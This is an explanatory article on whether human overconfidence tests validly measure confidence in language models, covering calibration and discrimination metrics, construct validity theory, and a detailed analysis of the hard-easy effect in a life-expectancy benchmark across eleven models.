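# Construct validity of human overconfidence tests applied to language models

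## What overconfidence tests measure and what construct validity asks

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. Psychologists measure it by having people answer questions and rate how sure they are of their answers, then comparing that confidence with the share of answers that are right. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same tests to large language models, and several have reported that the models overrate themselves much as people do. Whether that result means the same thing in a model as in a person is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A high score on an overconfidence test could reflect a poor sense of one's own knowledge or a habit of writing numbers near the top of the scale, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

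### The human test and the three forms of overconfidence

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Participants picked an answer and then gave the probability that it was correct, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Over many questions, their average confidence was higher than the share of questions they got right. This design, with one confidence rating per question, became standard.

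The word "overconfidence" covers more than this test can show. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the research literature into three forms:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five of ten quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated his score. About 64% of the empirical studies examined this form.
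- **Overplacement** is thinking that one is better than others. A student who guesses that her score was the best in the class, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself. About 5% of the studies examined it.
- **Overprecision** is being too certain that one's belief is true. The usual test poses a numerical question, such as the length of the Nile, and asks for a range that the participant is 90% sure contains the answer. Such ranges contain it less than half the time. About 31% of the studies examined this form.

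A single "how sure are you?" item mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure that she answered correctly has overestimated her performance on that question and has also held a belief too firmly, which is overprecision. To separate the two, a test must allow a person to be too sure that she did *badly*. On a ten-question quiz, she can be almost certain that she scored below four when she scored six, which is overprecision together with underestimation. This can't happen on the absinthe question, because someone excessively sure that "precious stone" was wrong would have chosen "liqueur". Moore and Healy therefore prefer to ask about the score on a whole set of questions. If a respondent assigns probabilities to all the possible scores, the mean of that distribution shows over- or underestimation and its width shows precision. Roughly 74% of the overestimation studies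 they counted had used the item-by-item design.

The distinction matters because the forms of overconfidence do not vary together. *Overconfidence Over the Lifespan*, a study of age and overconfidence, treats them as separate phenomena that arise at different times and in different ways, not as expressions of one construct. It is also unclear whether overconfidence is a stable trait. Li (2024) had people forecast baseball games, solve visual puzzles and guess weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks. Overprecision may be stable, depending on how researchers measure it, but different measures of precision agreed with one another less than they should. Finding a language model "overconfident" on single items therefore shows something narrower than the word suggests, and the human trait to which readers may compare it is in some doubt.

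### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a respondent answers *N* questions. Write *cᵢ* for the confidence on question *i*, as a number between 0 and 1, and *xᵢ* for the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The simplest score is average confidence minus accuracy:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i$$

A positive result means overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. Calibration is the agreement between average confidence and the share of answers that are right, and a difference of zero looks like perfect calibration. It can hide errors that cancel, though. If a respondent is right 70% of the time throughout, but claims 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, the difference is zero although every rating is off by 20 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting the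 answers into *B* bins by confidence and taking the gap within each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{c}_b - \bar{x}_b\right|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and the two barred terms are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin.

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence separates a respondent's right answers from the wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones,

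$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i > c_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[c_i = c_j]\right)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

A respondent can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Ana writes "80%" next to every answer. Ben writes "99%" next to his right answers and "95%" next to his wrong ones.

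| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence | 80% | 98.2% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | +18.2 points |
| ECE, with 95% and 99% in separate bins | 0 | 0.198 |
| ECE, with one bin from 90% to 100% | 0 | 0.182 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for deciding which answers to check because she gives every answer the same one. Ben is badly overconfident, yet discarding every answer he rates below 97% leaves all 80 right answers and no wrong ones. Ben's fault is also easier to fix. A reader who learns how often his "95%" answers are right can make him perfectly calibrated by relabeling his two numbers, whereas relabeling Ana's single number can't separate her right answers from her wrong ones. The table also shows that ECE depends on where the researcher draws the bins.

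Real models show the same split. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) present results for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on multiple-choice questions. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy, but its AUROC was 0.778, well above chance. They also caution, based on research on people, that apparent overconfidence can be the best policy for someone whose goals or rewards make one kind of error worse than another, so a calibration gap does not prove that self-assessment is faulty.

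AUROC also has a weakness. On a quiz that mixes trivial and impossible questions, a respondent can get a high AUROC just by noticing which questions look hard, which anyone reading the quiz could do. Psychologists developed another measure, meta-d', to remove the part of discrimination that comes from performance on the task.

### Three ways to read confidence from a language model

To learn how confident a person is, a researcher mostly has to ask, but a language model offers other options because of how it produces text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a program then picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities.

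**Stated confidence** is the probability or rating a model writes when asked how sure it is. The model generates this answer the same way it generates any other text.

**Token probability** is the probability that the model assigns to the words or option letter of its answer. On the absinthe question, a model might assign 0.92 to the letter for "liqueur" and 0.08 to the other letter. Free-text answers are harder to measure this way because the model can divide its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

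**Output consistency** is how often the model gives the same answer when a researcher samples it repeatedly. If seven answers out of ten agree, the value is 0.7. If the answers are free text, the researcher also has to decide which differently worded answers count as the same.

The three values can differ. A model could assign its answer a probability of 0.92, write "75%" when asked for its confidence, and give the same answer ten times out of ten. A finding about "the model's confidence" is incomplete unless it specifies which value the researchers used.

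Early studies used more than one of these measures. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when these were presented in the right format. For open questions, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. These predictions carried over only partly to other kinds of task and were poorly calibrated on new ones. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) tested chat models tuned with human feedback, many of which did not expose their token probabilities. Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities for their answers, often with half the calibration error.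 On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's error fell from 0.140 to 0.068 when the model wrote a probability next to its answer.

Comparing that result with others requires knowing how Tian and colleagues computed it. Stated confidence beat a "conditional probability" that they estimated from ten sampled answers, which is a measure of output consistency. Their version of ECE squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and their "AUC" tracks accuracy as the system answers more or fewer of the questions, so it is not AUROC. The ranking of methods may even reverse on discrimination, since Steyvers and Peters conclude from later studies that token probabilities tend to separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does.

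Stated confidence is the natural measure for comparing models with people, since human participants also give a number on request. Token probability is closer to an outside measurement of the system. Steyvers and Peters liken it to evidence from animals. A rat cannot rate its confidence, but it waits longer for a food reward after some decisions than after others, and its waiting times follow the same pattern as the explicit ratings of humans and monkeys.

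### Construct validity

A formula specifies how to compute a score, but not what the score measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the standard treatment of that second problem. An employer who wants only to predict job performance from a block-stacking test needs only the correlation between the two. A psychologist who says that a test measures anxiety is also interpreting the score, and that interpretation can be wrong even if the test's correlations are accurate.

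In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and choosing between them requires other evidence. If X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, anxiety becomes the better interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that ties a construct to observations and to other constructs a nomological network. An interpretation of a test is justified when the data show the relations that the network predicts but not those it rules out.

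If confidence ratings reflect a respondent's monitoring of its own knowledge, they should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, stay consistent when the scale changes from percentages to words, respond to feedback, and match how the respondent acts when wrong answers are penalized. One correlation in the expected direction supports only a small part of these expectations.

Cronbach and Meehl also describe evidence that can count against an interpretation. One kind comes from changing the instructions. If scores swing widely between "tell the truth" and "make yourself look good to an employer", the test is weaker evidence of what the person is normally like. Another kind comes from examining how the scores are calculated. Psychologists had measured "empathy" by how well a judge predicted someone else's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis then showed that the scores depended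 on several attributes of the judge that affected the judge's view of anybody, so they were not evidence of skill at reading a particular person. Overconfidence scores need the same scrutiny. A respondent who writes "75%" every time, without assessing anything, will score as overconfident on a hard quiz and underconfident on an easy one, a pattern known in people as the hard-easy effect.

Later theorists, especially the psychometrician Samuel Messick, treated construct validity as the overarching concept and the other kinds of validity as sources of evidence for it. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced two of those kinds in 1959. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of one construct, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between measures of different constructs. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits, each with several methods, so that a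 researcher could see whether scores are similar because they measure the same trait or only because they come from the same method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this idea to 56 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for AI) and 53 models. They tested whether benchmarks said to measure the same concept rank the models in the same order. A shared answer format predicted similarity between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did, with regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138. A widely used test of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. One of its questions describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, so a model can fail through prejudice or poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues did not correct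 for general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once and so make the concepts harder to tell apart. Still, the format result matters for confidence research because many experiments request a number from 0 to 100, and agreement between two of them may come from that shared scale.

Comparing people with models adds a further condition, measurement invariance. A test is invariant across two populations if respondents with the same level of the attribute have the same chance of each score, whichever population they belong to. With *X* for the score, *η* for the attribute and *g* for the group:

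$$P(X \mid \eta, g) = P(X \mid \eta)$$

If the condition fails, the test itself may produce a difference or a similarity between the groups' averages. Cronbach and Meehl raised an early version of this issue when they listed how "culture-free" a test is among the questions of construct validity. But they had human groups in mind, and defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people".

There are reasons to doubt invariance between people and language models. Developers tune chat models toward answers that human raters like, and Steyvers and Peters report that raters tend to dislike expressions of uncertainty. If a model rarely says "I'm not sure," the raters' preferences could be the reason. The text that models learn from also contains quizzes with their answers and published studies of overconfidence. The number of respondents is uncertain too, because running one model a hundred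 times produces a hundred answer sheets from a single system, which is not the same as a sample of a hundred people.

Comparing people and language models is still possible in principle. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although the two measuring procedures have nothing in common. A theory of heat justifies using the same word by connecting both procedures to one quantity. Confidence research has no comparably strong theory that covers both people and language models, so the argument for comparing them relies too heavily on the similarity of the procedures.

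Psychologists have often neglected to validate their own tests. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown, and that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures. Some established tests may lack good evidence of validity even for people, and being established in psychology does not make a test valid for language models.

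### Validity in language-model benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how AI researchers handle these questions when they build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522 for human review. Twenty-nine experts selected 445 of these and recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, its task, its scoring method and the conclusions its makers drew.

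Nearly every article had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, either because many rival definitions exist or because no clear one does. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and about a third compared the results with a human baseline. Many benchmarks also drew on human exams and other existing material, which raises the chance that the questions were in a model's training data.

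Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations in response to these faults. Researchers should define the phenomenon, measure it without mixing in other abilities, choose representative questions, acknowledge the limits of reused material, check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics when comparing models, analyze the errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. The review's percentages are approximate. Agreement was moderate on the 46 articles that two reviewers coded (an average kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review.

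Overconfidence tests on language models can have most of the same faults. They borrow questions from human studies, and "overconfidence" has at least three meanings. Asking a model for a percentage tests how it handles numbers and instructions, as well as any self-knowledge it has.

### Pattern, mechanism and metacognition

Papers that give overconfidence tests to models tend to move among three claims of very different strength.

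The *pattern claim* is that a model's answers show the same statistical pattern as people's. To support it, a researcher gives people and models the same test and compares their scores, using enough questions and models to rule out chance. The claim can matter whatever causes the pattern, because a model that writes "95%" next to wrong answers can mislead its users.

The *mechanism claim* is that the pattern has the same cause in models as in people. A shared pattern does not establish this, because different causes can produce the same scores, as the respondent who always writes "75%" shows. Steyvers and Peters note that people and models show similar overconfidence, and that the models' version may come from their training data. They write that a person's confidence judgment is typically thought to rest on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the internal states that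 led to the answer. Language models may not form such a representation unless prompted to. Consistency is one possible common cause. On one theory, human certainty arises from how well the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other, and output consistency in a model looks similar. But a researcher who samples a model ten times and counts the matching answers needs further evidence to show that the model uses anything like that count when it writes "80%".

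The *metacognition claim* is that the model monitors its own knowledge or processing. To support it, a confidence rating has to carry information about the respondent's own state that an observer could not get from the question or the visible text. Psychologists call this privileged access. A mechanism shared by people and models would not be enough. For example, if both lower their confidence when a question is about an obscure topic, the shared cause lies in the question, and an observer who knew nothing about the respondent could give equally good ratings.

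The claim is also loosely defined. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed account of what metacognition in a language model would be. Psychologists usually divide it into monitoring one's own thinking and controlling what one does next. In papers on models, the word can refer to a judgment of competence based on internal representations, to an internal belief, true or not, that one knows something, or just to revising a draft after feedback. Some researchers hold that models have no real metacognition and only reproduce its outward signs from patterns in their training text. Cronbach and Meehl warned that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept substantially the same network of laws around it. Two researchers with different definitions can disagree about whether the same AUROC shows metacognition, and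 more data of the same kind will not settle the disagreement.

The metacognition claim could also be true when the mechanism claim is false. A model might track what it does and doesn't know through a process that has no counterpart in human thought, and its confidence ratings might then be very different from a person's.

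## The hard-easy effect in a life-expectancy task

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found this hard-easy effect. They propose that it arises in both people and models because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. This explanation is harder to assess than the effect itself, because psychologists have disputed since the early 1990s whether the human effect is a bias in thinking or a side effect of how researchers choose questions and compute scores.

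### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Five of the models are marketed as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025. They answered true/false trivia, science questions, reading questions from the SAT and logic puzzles from the LSAT, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. On multiple-choice questions, they assigned a probability to every option.

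Over all the question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. These averages depend on the mix of questions. If the six sets count equally, the published results average about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy. Models were mostly overconfident on the logic puzzles and underconfident on the science and reading questions. Claude Haiku 3 had nearly the same average confidence on the reading questions (67.5%) and the logic puzzles (67.4%), but it got 88.4% of the reading questions right and only 29.1% of the puzzles. GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles, where it got 36.1% right, than on the reading questions, where it got 93.1% right.

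Reading questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so comparisons like this can't isolate the effect of difficulty. Data cleaning may also have affected the results. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable format, which cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 responses that hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", although those may have expressed doubt most plainly.

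A fifth set, HaluEval, instead measures a model's confidence in answers it did not write. The researchers presented each supplied answer to the model as its own earlier answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. Because 52.12% of the supplied answers were correct, every model had the same "accuracy" regardless of what it knew. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average confidence of 95.7%, which is a poor result for anyone who wants the model to catch errors.

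### How LifeEval works

Michael and colleagues built the sixth set, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. A typical question describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model writes a short line of reasoning, estimates his age at death (say, 78) and gives its confidence (say, 0.35) that the estimate is within 5 years of the truth. The 808 questions vary the person's sex, the minimum age and the radius around the estimate (1, 5, 10 or 20 years).

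The researchers score the guess against life tables from the US Social Security Administration. For each sex *s* and age *i*, the tables give *qᵢ(s)*, the probability that someone who reaches that age dies at it. A person who is alive at age *a* reaches age *i* by surviving every year in between, which has the probability

$$S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

The probability that a guess *k* falls within *r* years of the actual age at death is then

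$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s)$$

For a guess of 78 and a radius of 5, the sum runs from age 73 to age 83. The resulting probability replaces accuracy in the overconfidence score, so the researchers can score an answer without observing an actual man's age at death. They had originally planned to mark each guess as a hit or a miss, and the change is important for interpreting the result.

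The maximum achievable score on a question is the probability that the best possible guess is correct, and the researchers define difficulty as 1 minus that score. If a man has already reached 80, a good guess is very likely to fall within 20 years of the truth. If only the person's sex is known and the guess must fall within one year, even the best guess will usually miss. The maximum achievable score averages 56.8% across all questions. Ten of the eleven models averaged between 53% and 55%, and the smaller Llama model averaged 48.4%. Since most models guessed about equally well, the differences in their overconfidence come almost entirely from their confidence ratings.

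At the 1-year radius, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. At the 20-year radius, average confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident by 24.6 points on the hardest questions and underconfident by 11.5 points on the easiest.

### What the slope measures

To summarize the effect for each model, Michael and colleagues regress overconfidence on difficulty and report the slope. A simple linear model shows what this number means. Let *A* be accuracy and suppose that confidence is *C = a + bA*, where *b* is the number of points by which confidence rises when accuracy rises by one point. With difficulty *D* = 1 − *A*, overconfidence is

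$$C-A \;=\; a-(1-b)A \;=\; \bigl[a-(1-b)\bigr]+(1-b)\,D$$

Overconfidence therefore rises with difficulty at the rate 1 − *b*. This rate is 0 if confidence follows accuracy point for point (*b* = 1) and 1 if a respondent always reports the same confidence (*b* = 0).

Suppose Carla and Dan take four tests, and both have accuracies of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Carla's confidence on each test is 0.375 + 0.5 × accuracy, and Dan's is always 0.75.

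| Accuracy | Carla's confidence | Carla's overconfidence | Dan's confidence | Dan's overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.850 | −0.100 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.775 | −0.025 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.675 | +0.075 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.525 | +0.225 | 0.75 | +0.45 |

Difficulty rises by 0.65 from the easiest test to the hardest. Over that range, Carla's overconfidence rises by 0.325 (a slope of 0.5) and Dan's by 0.65 (a slope of 1). Both show the hard-easy effect, switching from underconfidence to overconfidence as accuracy falls below 0.75. But Carla's ratings put the four tests in the right order, while Dan's contain no information about them.

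The models range from nearly perfect responsiveness to almost none. The last column below gives the share of responses that clearly used specific life-table figures, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Model | Group | Average confidence | Slope | Clear use of table figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
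| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

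The slopes average 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's slope is 0.996, almost the same as Dan's. The model may not have written the same number every time, because ratings that vary for reasons unrelated to difficulty also give a slope of 1. Either way, a user couldn't have used its ratings to tell which questions were hard.

Michael and colleagues measure difficulty by the best possible guess, not by the model's own guess. A model with constant confidence therefore scores exactly 1 only if its guesses fall short of the best ones by the same amount at every level of difficulty. This matters little for models whose guesses are close to optimal, but it makes the slope of the smaller Llama model harder to interpret.

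The averages for the shortest and longest radius give a rough check. True probability rises by 82.4 points between them and confidence by 46.3, so *b* is about 0.56 and the slope about 0.44, compared with a mean of 0.48 for the eleven published slopes. A line through the same two points crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence where the true probability is about 66%.

### The dispute over the human effect

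Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described the hard-easy effect in people in 1977. On general-knowledge questions with two options, people were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% right and underconfident when they got more. Some psychologists attributed overconfidence to biased thinking, such as searching memory for evidence that favors the answer already chosen, while others began to suspect that the tests were responsible.

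Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed overconfidence to the choice of questions. On their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger relies on a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top soccer league. Among pairs of large West German cities where only one had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this pattern will be about 91% confident, which is accurate for pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north (Rome is). The usual cues mislead people on such questions, so accuracy falls while confidence stays the same.

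Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 comparisons between randomly drawn cities. On the general-knowledge questions, the students were 66.7% confident and 52.9% right. On the city questions, they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% right, so their overconfidence disappeared. It returned when the researchers picked out city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, which showed that the subject matter was not responsible. Warning the students about overconfidence did not eliminate it, nor did offering a prize for the best performance.

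Critics replied that the random city pairs were easier, so the hard-easy effect explained the result. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) examined that reply with 130 data sets from two-option questions. Average confidence was 73% both for questions that researchers had sampled at random and for questions they had selected, but accuracy was 72% for the random questions and 64% for the selected ones. Among hard sets matched at 65% accuracy, overconfidence was still twice as large for the selected questions (10 points against 5). The way researchers pick questions therefore has its own effect, although a smaller hard-easy effect also appeared in the random samples.

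Random error can produce much of the remaining effect. Some studies found people underconfident and others found them overconfident. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that accurate judgments reported with random error can generate both results. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other, which is called regression to the mean. If a researcher selects the tests with the lowest accuracy, confidence on those tests will usually be less extreme, which looks like overconfidence.

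Juslin and colleagues separate two further effects of error. The first comes from the limits of the rating scale. When ratings must lie between 50% and 100%, someone who means 100% can err only downward and someone who means 50% can err only upward, so average ratings are too low on the easiest questions and too high on the hardest. The second comes from luck in the score. Suppose four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and say so, but on one short quiz two of them get 80% right and two get 70%. The higher scorers look underconfident by five points and the lower scorers overconfident by five, although all four judged their accuracy correctly. This error affects the hard-easy comparison because the same score is used both to measure difficulty and to calculate overconfidence.

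These corrections make the human effect considerably smaller. In the same units as the LifeEval slopes, the reviewed studies had a slope of 0.72 for selected questions and 0.53 for randomly sampled ones. Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets, which had a slope of 0.63 before correction. Allowing for scale ends alone reduced the slope to 0.41, and allowing for luck in the score alone reduced it to 0.42. Both corrections together reduced it to 0.20, which was not reliably different from zero. They caution that the combined result depends on the assumptions behind both corrections.

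Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, turned the criticism into a general result. In terms of the slope used here, with *r* for the correlation between confidence and accuracy across tests and *sd* for their standard deviations, his derivation amounts to

$$\text{slope}=1-r\,\frac{sd(C)}{sd(A)}$$

The slope is positive whenever *r* times the spread of confidence is smaller than the spread of accuracy. A student who writes ratings at random has *r* = 0 and a slope of 1. A perfect judge, whose rating on each question equals her chance of getting it right, also shows the effect, because luck makes her scores vary more than her ratings. Merkle concluded that nearly every judge shows the effect on nearly every realistic test, so the effect can't separate good judges from bad ones or support one theory of confidence over another.

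The same problem affects the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that low scorers overrate their performance compared with others while high scorers slightly underrate theirs. In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning attributed it to metacognition, arguing that people who lack a skill also lack the ability to notice their mistakes. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, proposed a simpler explanation that combines regression to the mean with people's general tendency to rate themselves above average. In their replication, none of the other variables they tried explained the pattern. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, an article from the British Psychological Society, describes the usual analysis as "double dipping" because researchers use the same test score both to rank people by ability and to decide who overestimated.

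The logic puzzles in the study by Michael and colleagues show a similar pattern across models. Seven models got between 29% and 45% right, and their confidence averaged 78%. The other four got between 95% and 97% right, and their confidence averaged 94%. The weak models were overconfident by about 41 points and the strong ones underconfident by about 2. Luck on 86 questions can't explain a difference this large. The pattern follows from confidence differing by 16 points between the two groups while accuracy differs by 59, so weak models need not have especially poor self-insight for it to appear.

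### What the life tables remove

LifeEval avoids several of the problems in the human studies. Its questions run through combinations of age, sex and radius, so nobody picked them for being misleading. However, the researchers' choice of four radii affects average overconfidence. The models would look badly overconfident if tested only at the 1-year radius, and underconfident if tested only at the 20-year radius. The slope depends less on which radii are chosen.

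LifeEval also removes luck from the score by giving each guess its true probability of being correct instead of marking it as a hit or a miss. As a result, a perfect judge gets a slope of exactly 0 and a judge who ignores the question gets about 1. Merkle's objection that the hard-easy effect can't be used to distinguish the two therefore doesn't apply to LifeEval. This is the design's main advance over the classic human test, and the original plan to score hits and misses would have lost at least part of it.

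Random error in the ratings is also less likely to produce a hard-easy effect in this task. If a model's confidence equals the true probability plus an error that averages zero, its average overconfidence is zero at every level of difficulty, so there is no hard-easy effect. Error can still shift average ratings near the ends of the scale, because ratings cannot go below 0 or above 1. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of people's response error at about 0.02, which is a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Normally distributed error of that size, cut off at the ends of the scale, would raise an average rating of 9.6% to about 12% and lower one of 92.0% to about 89.5%. The models' averages were 34.2% and 80.5%. Error could raise the lower average to 34.2% only if it were so large that most ratings were at 0 or 1.

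The remaining effect is a compressed response, in which confidence moves in the right direction but not far enough. This is clearer in LifeEval than in most human studies, which makes a direct comparison difficult. The chat models' average slope of 0.732 is almost the same as the 0.72 that Juslin and colleagues found for people on selected questions. But the human figure is affected by luck in the scores and a scale that starts at 50%, and it compares different studies with different participants. The corrected human figure of 0.20 is closer to the reasoning models' average. Michael and colleagues did not give LifeEval to people, so there is no human slope on the same task to show which similarity is meaningful.

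They describe their demonstration of the effect in AI as novel, although Xu and colleagues had already compared models' confidence across difficulty levels in 2025. The pattern claim is well supported in a broad sense, since overconfidence rises with difficulty in people and in all eleven models. It is unknown whether overconfidence rises by the same amount when people and models face the same questions.

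### Random error, a default number or a prior

Michael and colleagues argue that the same explanation accounts for the hard-easy effect in people and models. A harder task lowers accuracy directly, but it lowers confidence only to the extent that the respondent notices the difficulty. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will fall too little on hard tasks and rise too little on easy ones. This explanation doesn't require the motives that some psychologists attribute to people, such as a wish to feel competent. Noise should produce the effect in both people and models, whereas one might expect models to be less biased if those motives fully explained it. Michael and colleagues think noise is only part of the explanation, adding that any fallible respondent lacks some relevant information without knowing it, and that training on human feedback may reward a confident tone.

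The argument is simple, and it gives a reason to doubt that the human effect requires vanity. It is weaker as a claim about mechanism because several different processes fit the phrase "noisy signal". Merkle makes the related point that saying people's confidence is insensitive to difficulty describes the data more than it explains them. At least three processes could produce a compressed response in a model.

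A model might form a good estimate and add random error when it writes the number. As the calculation above shows, error of the size found in people accounts for only a small part of the LifeEval result.

The model might instead have a default number, such as 0.8, that it usually writes because similar numbers are common in its training text or because raters preferred them. If it wrote the default half the time and the true probability the other half, its average confidence would follow a line like Carla's. The chat models gave multiples of 5% in 91.4% of their ratings, which is compatible with having a few habitual answers, although people round in the same way.

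A model might also shrink an uncertain estimate toward a prior expectation, which can be a sensible thing to do. Let *s* be a noisy estimate of the true probability, *m* the probability that the respondent expects before looking closely at the question, and *w* the weight given to the estimate:

$$C = w\,s+(1-w)\,m$$

If the noise in *s* averages zero, average confidence is *wA* + (1 − *w*)*m* and the slope is 1 − *w*. In Carla's formula, *w* is 0.5 and *m* is 0.75. A rational respondent should put more weight on the prior when the estimate is less reliable, which makes the hard-easy effect larger. Moore and Healy use this kind of shrinkage to explain over- and underestimation in people. *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015) similarly derives both the hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger effect from a simple Bayesian model of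 people who are unsure of their ability and have trouble telling levels of difficulty apart.

Repeated sampling could help to tell these processes apart. Suppose a researcher asks a model the same LifeEval question a hundred times, with random sampling turned on. If the error is random, the ratings should scatter around the true probability, and averaging them should remove most of the slope. If the model falls back on a default number, it should give that number every time, or often with more responsive ratings in between, and the slope should remain after averaging. If the model shrinks its estimates toward a prior, the slope should also remain, but the ratings should cluster around a point between the true probability and the prior. That point should shift if the researcher changes the prior, for instance by truthfully telling the model that most questions in the set are hard. Rewording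 the questions would also help, because an error tied to a particular wording can recur every time the model sees it.

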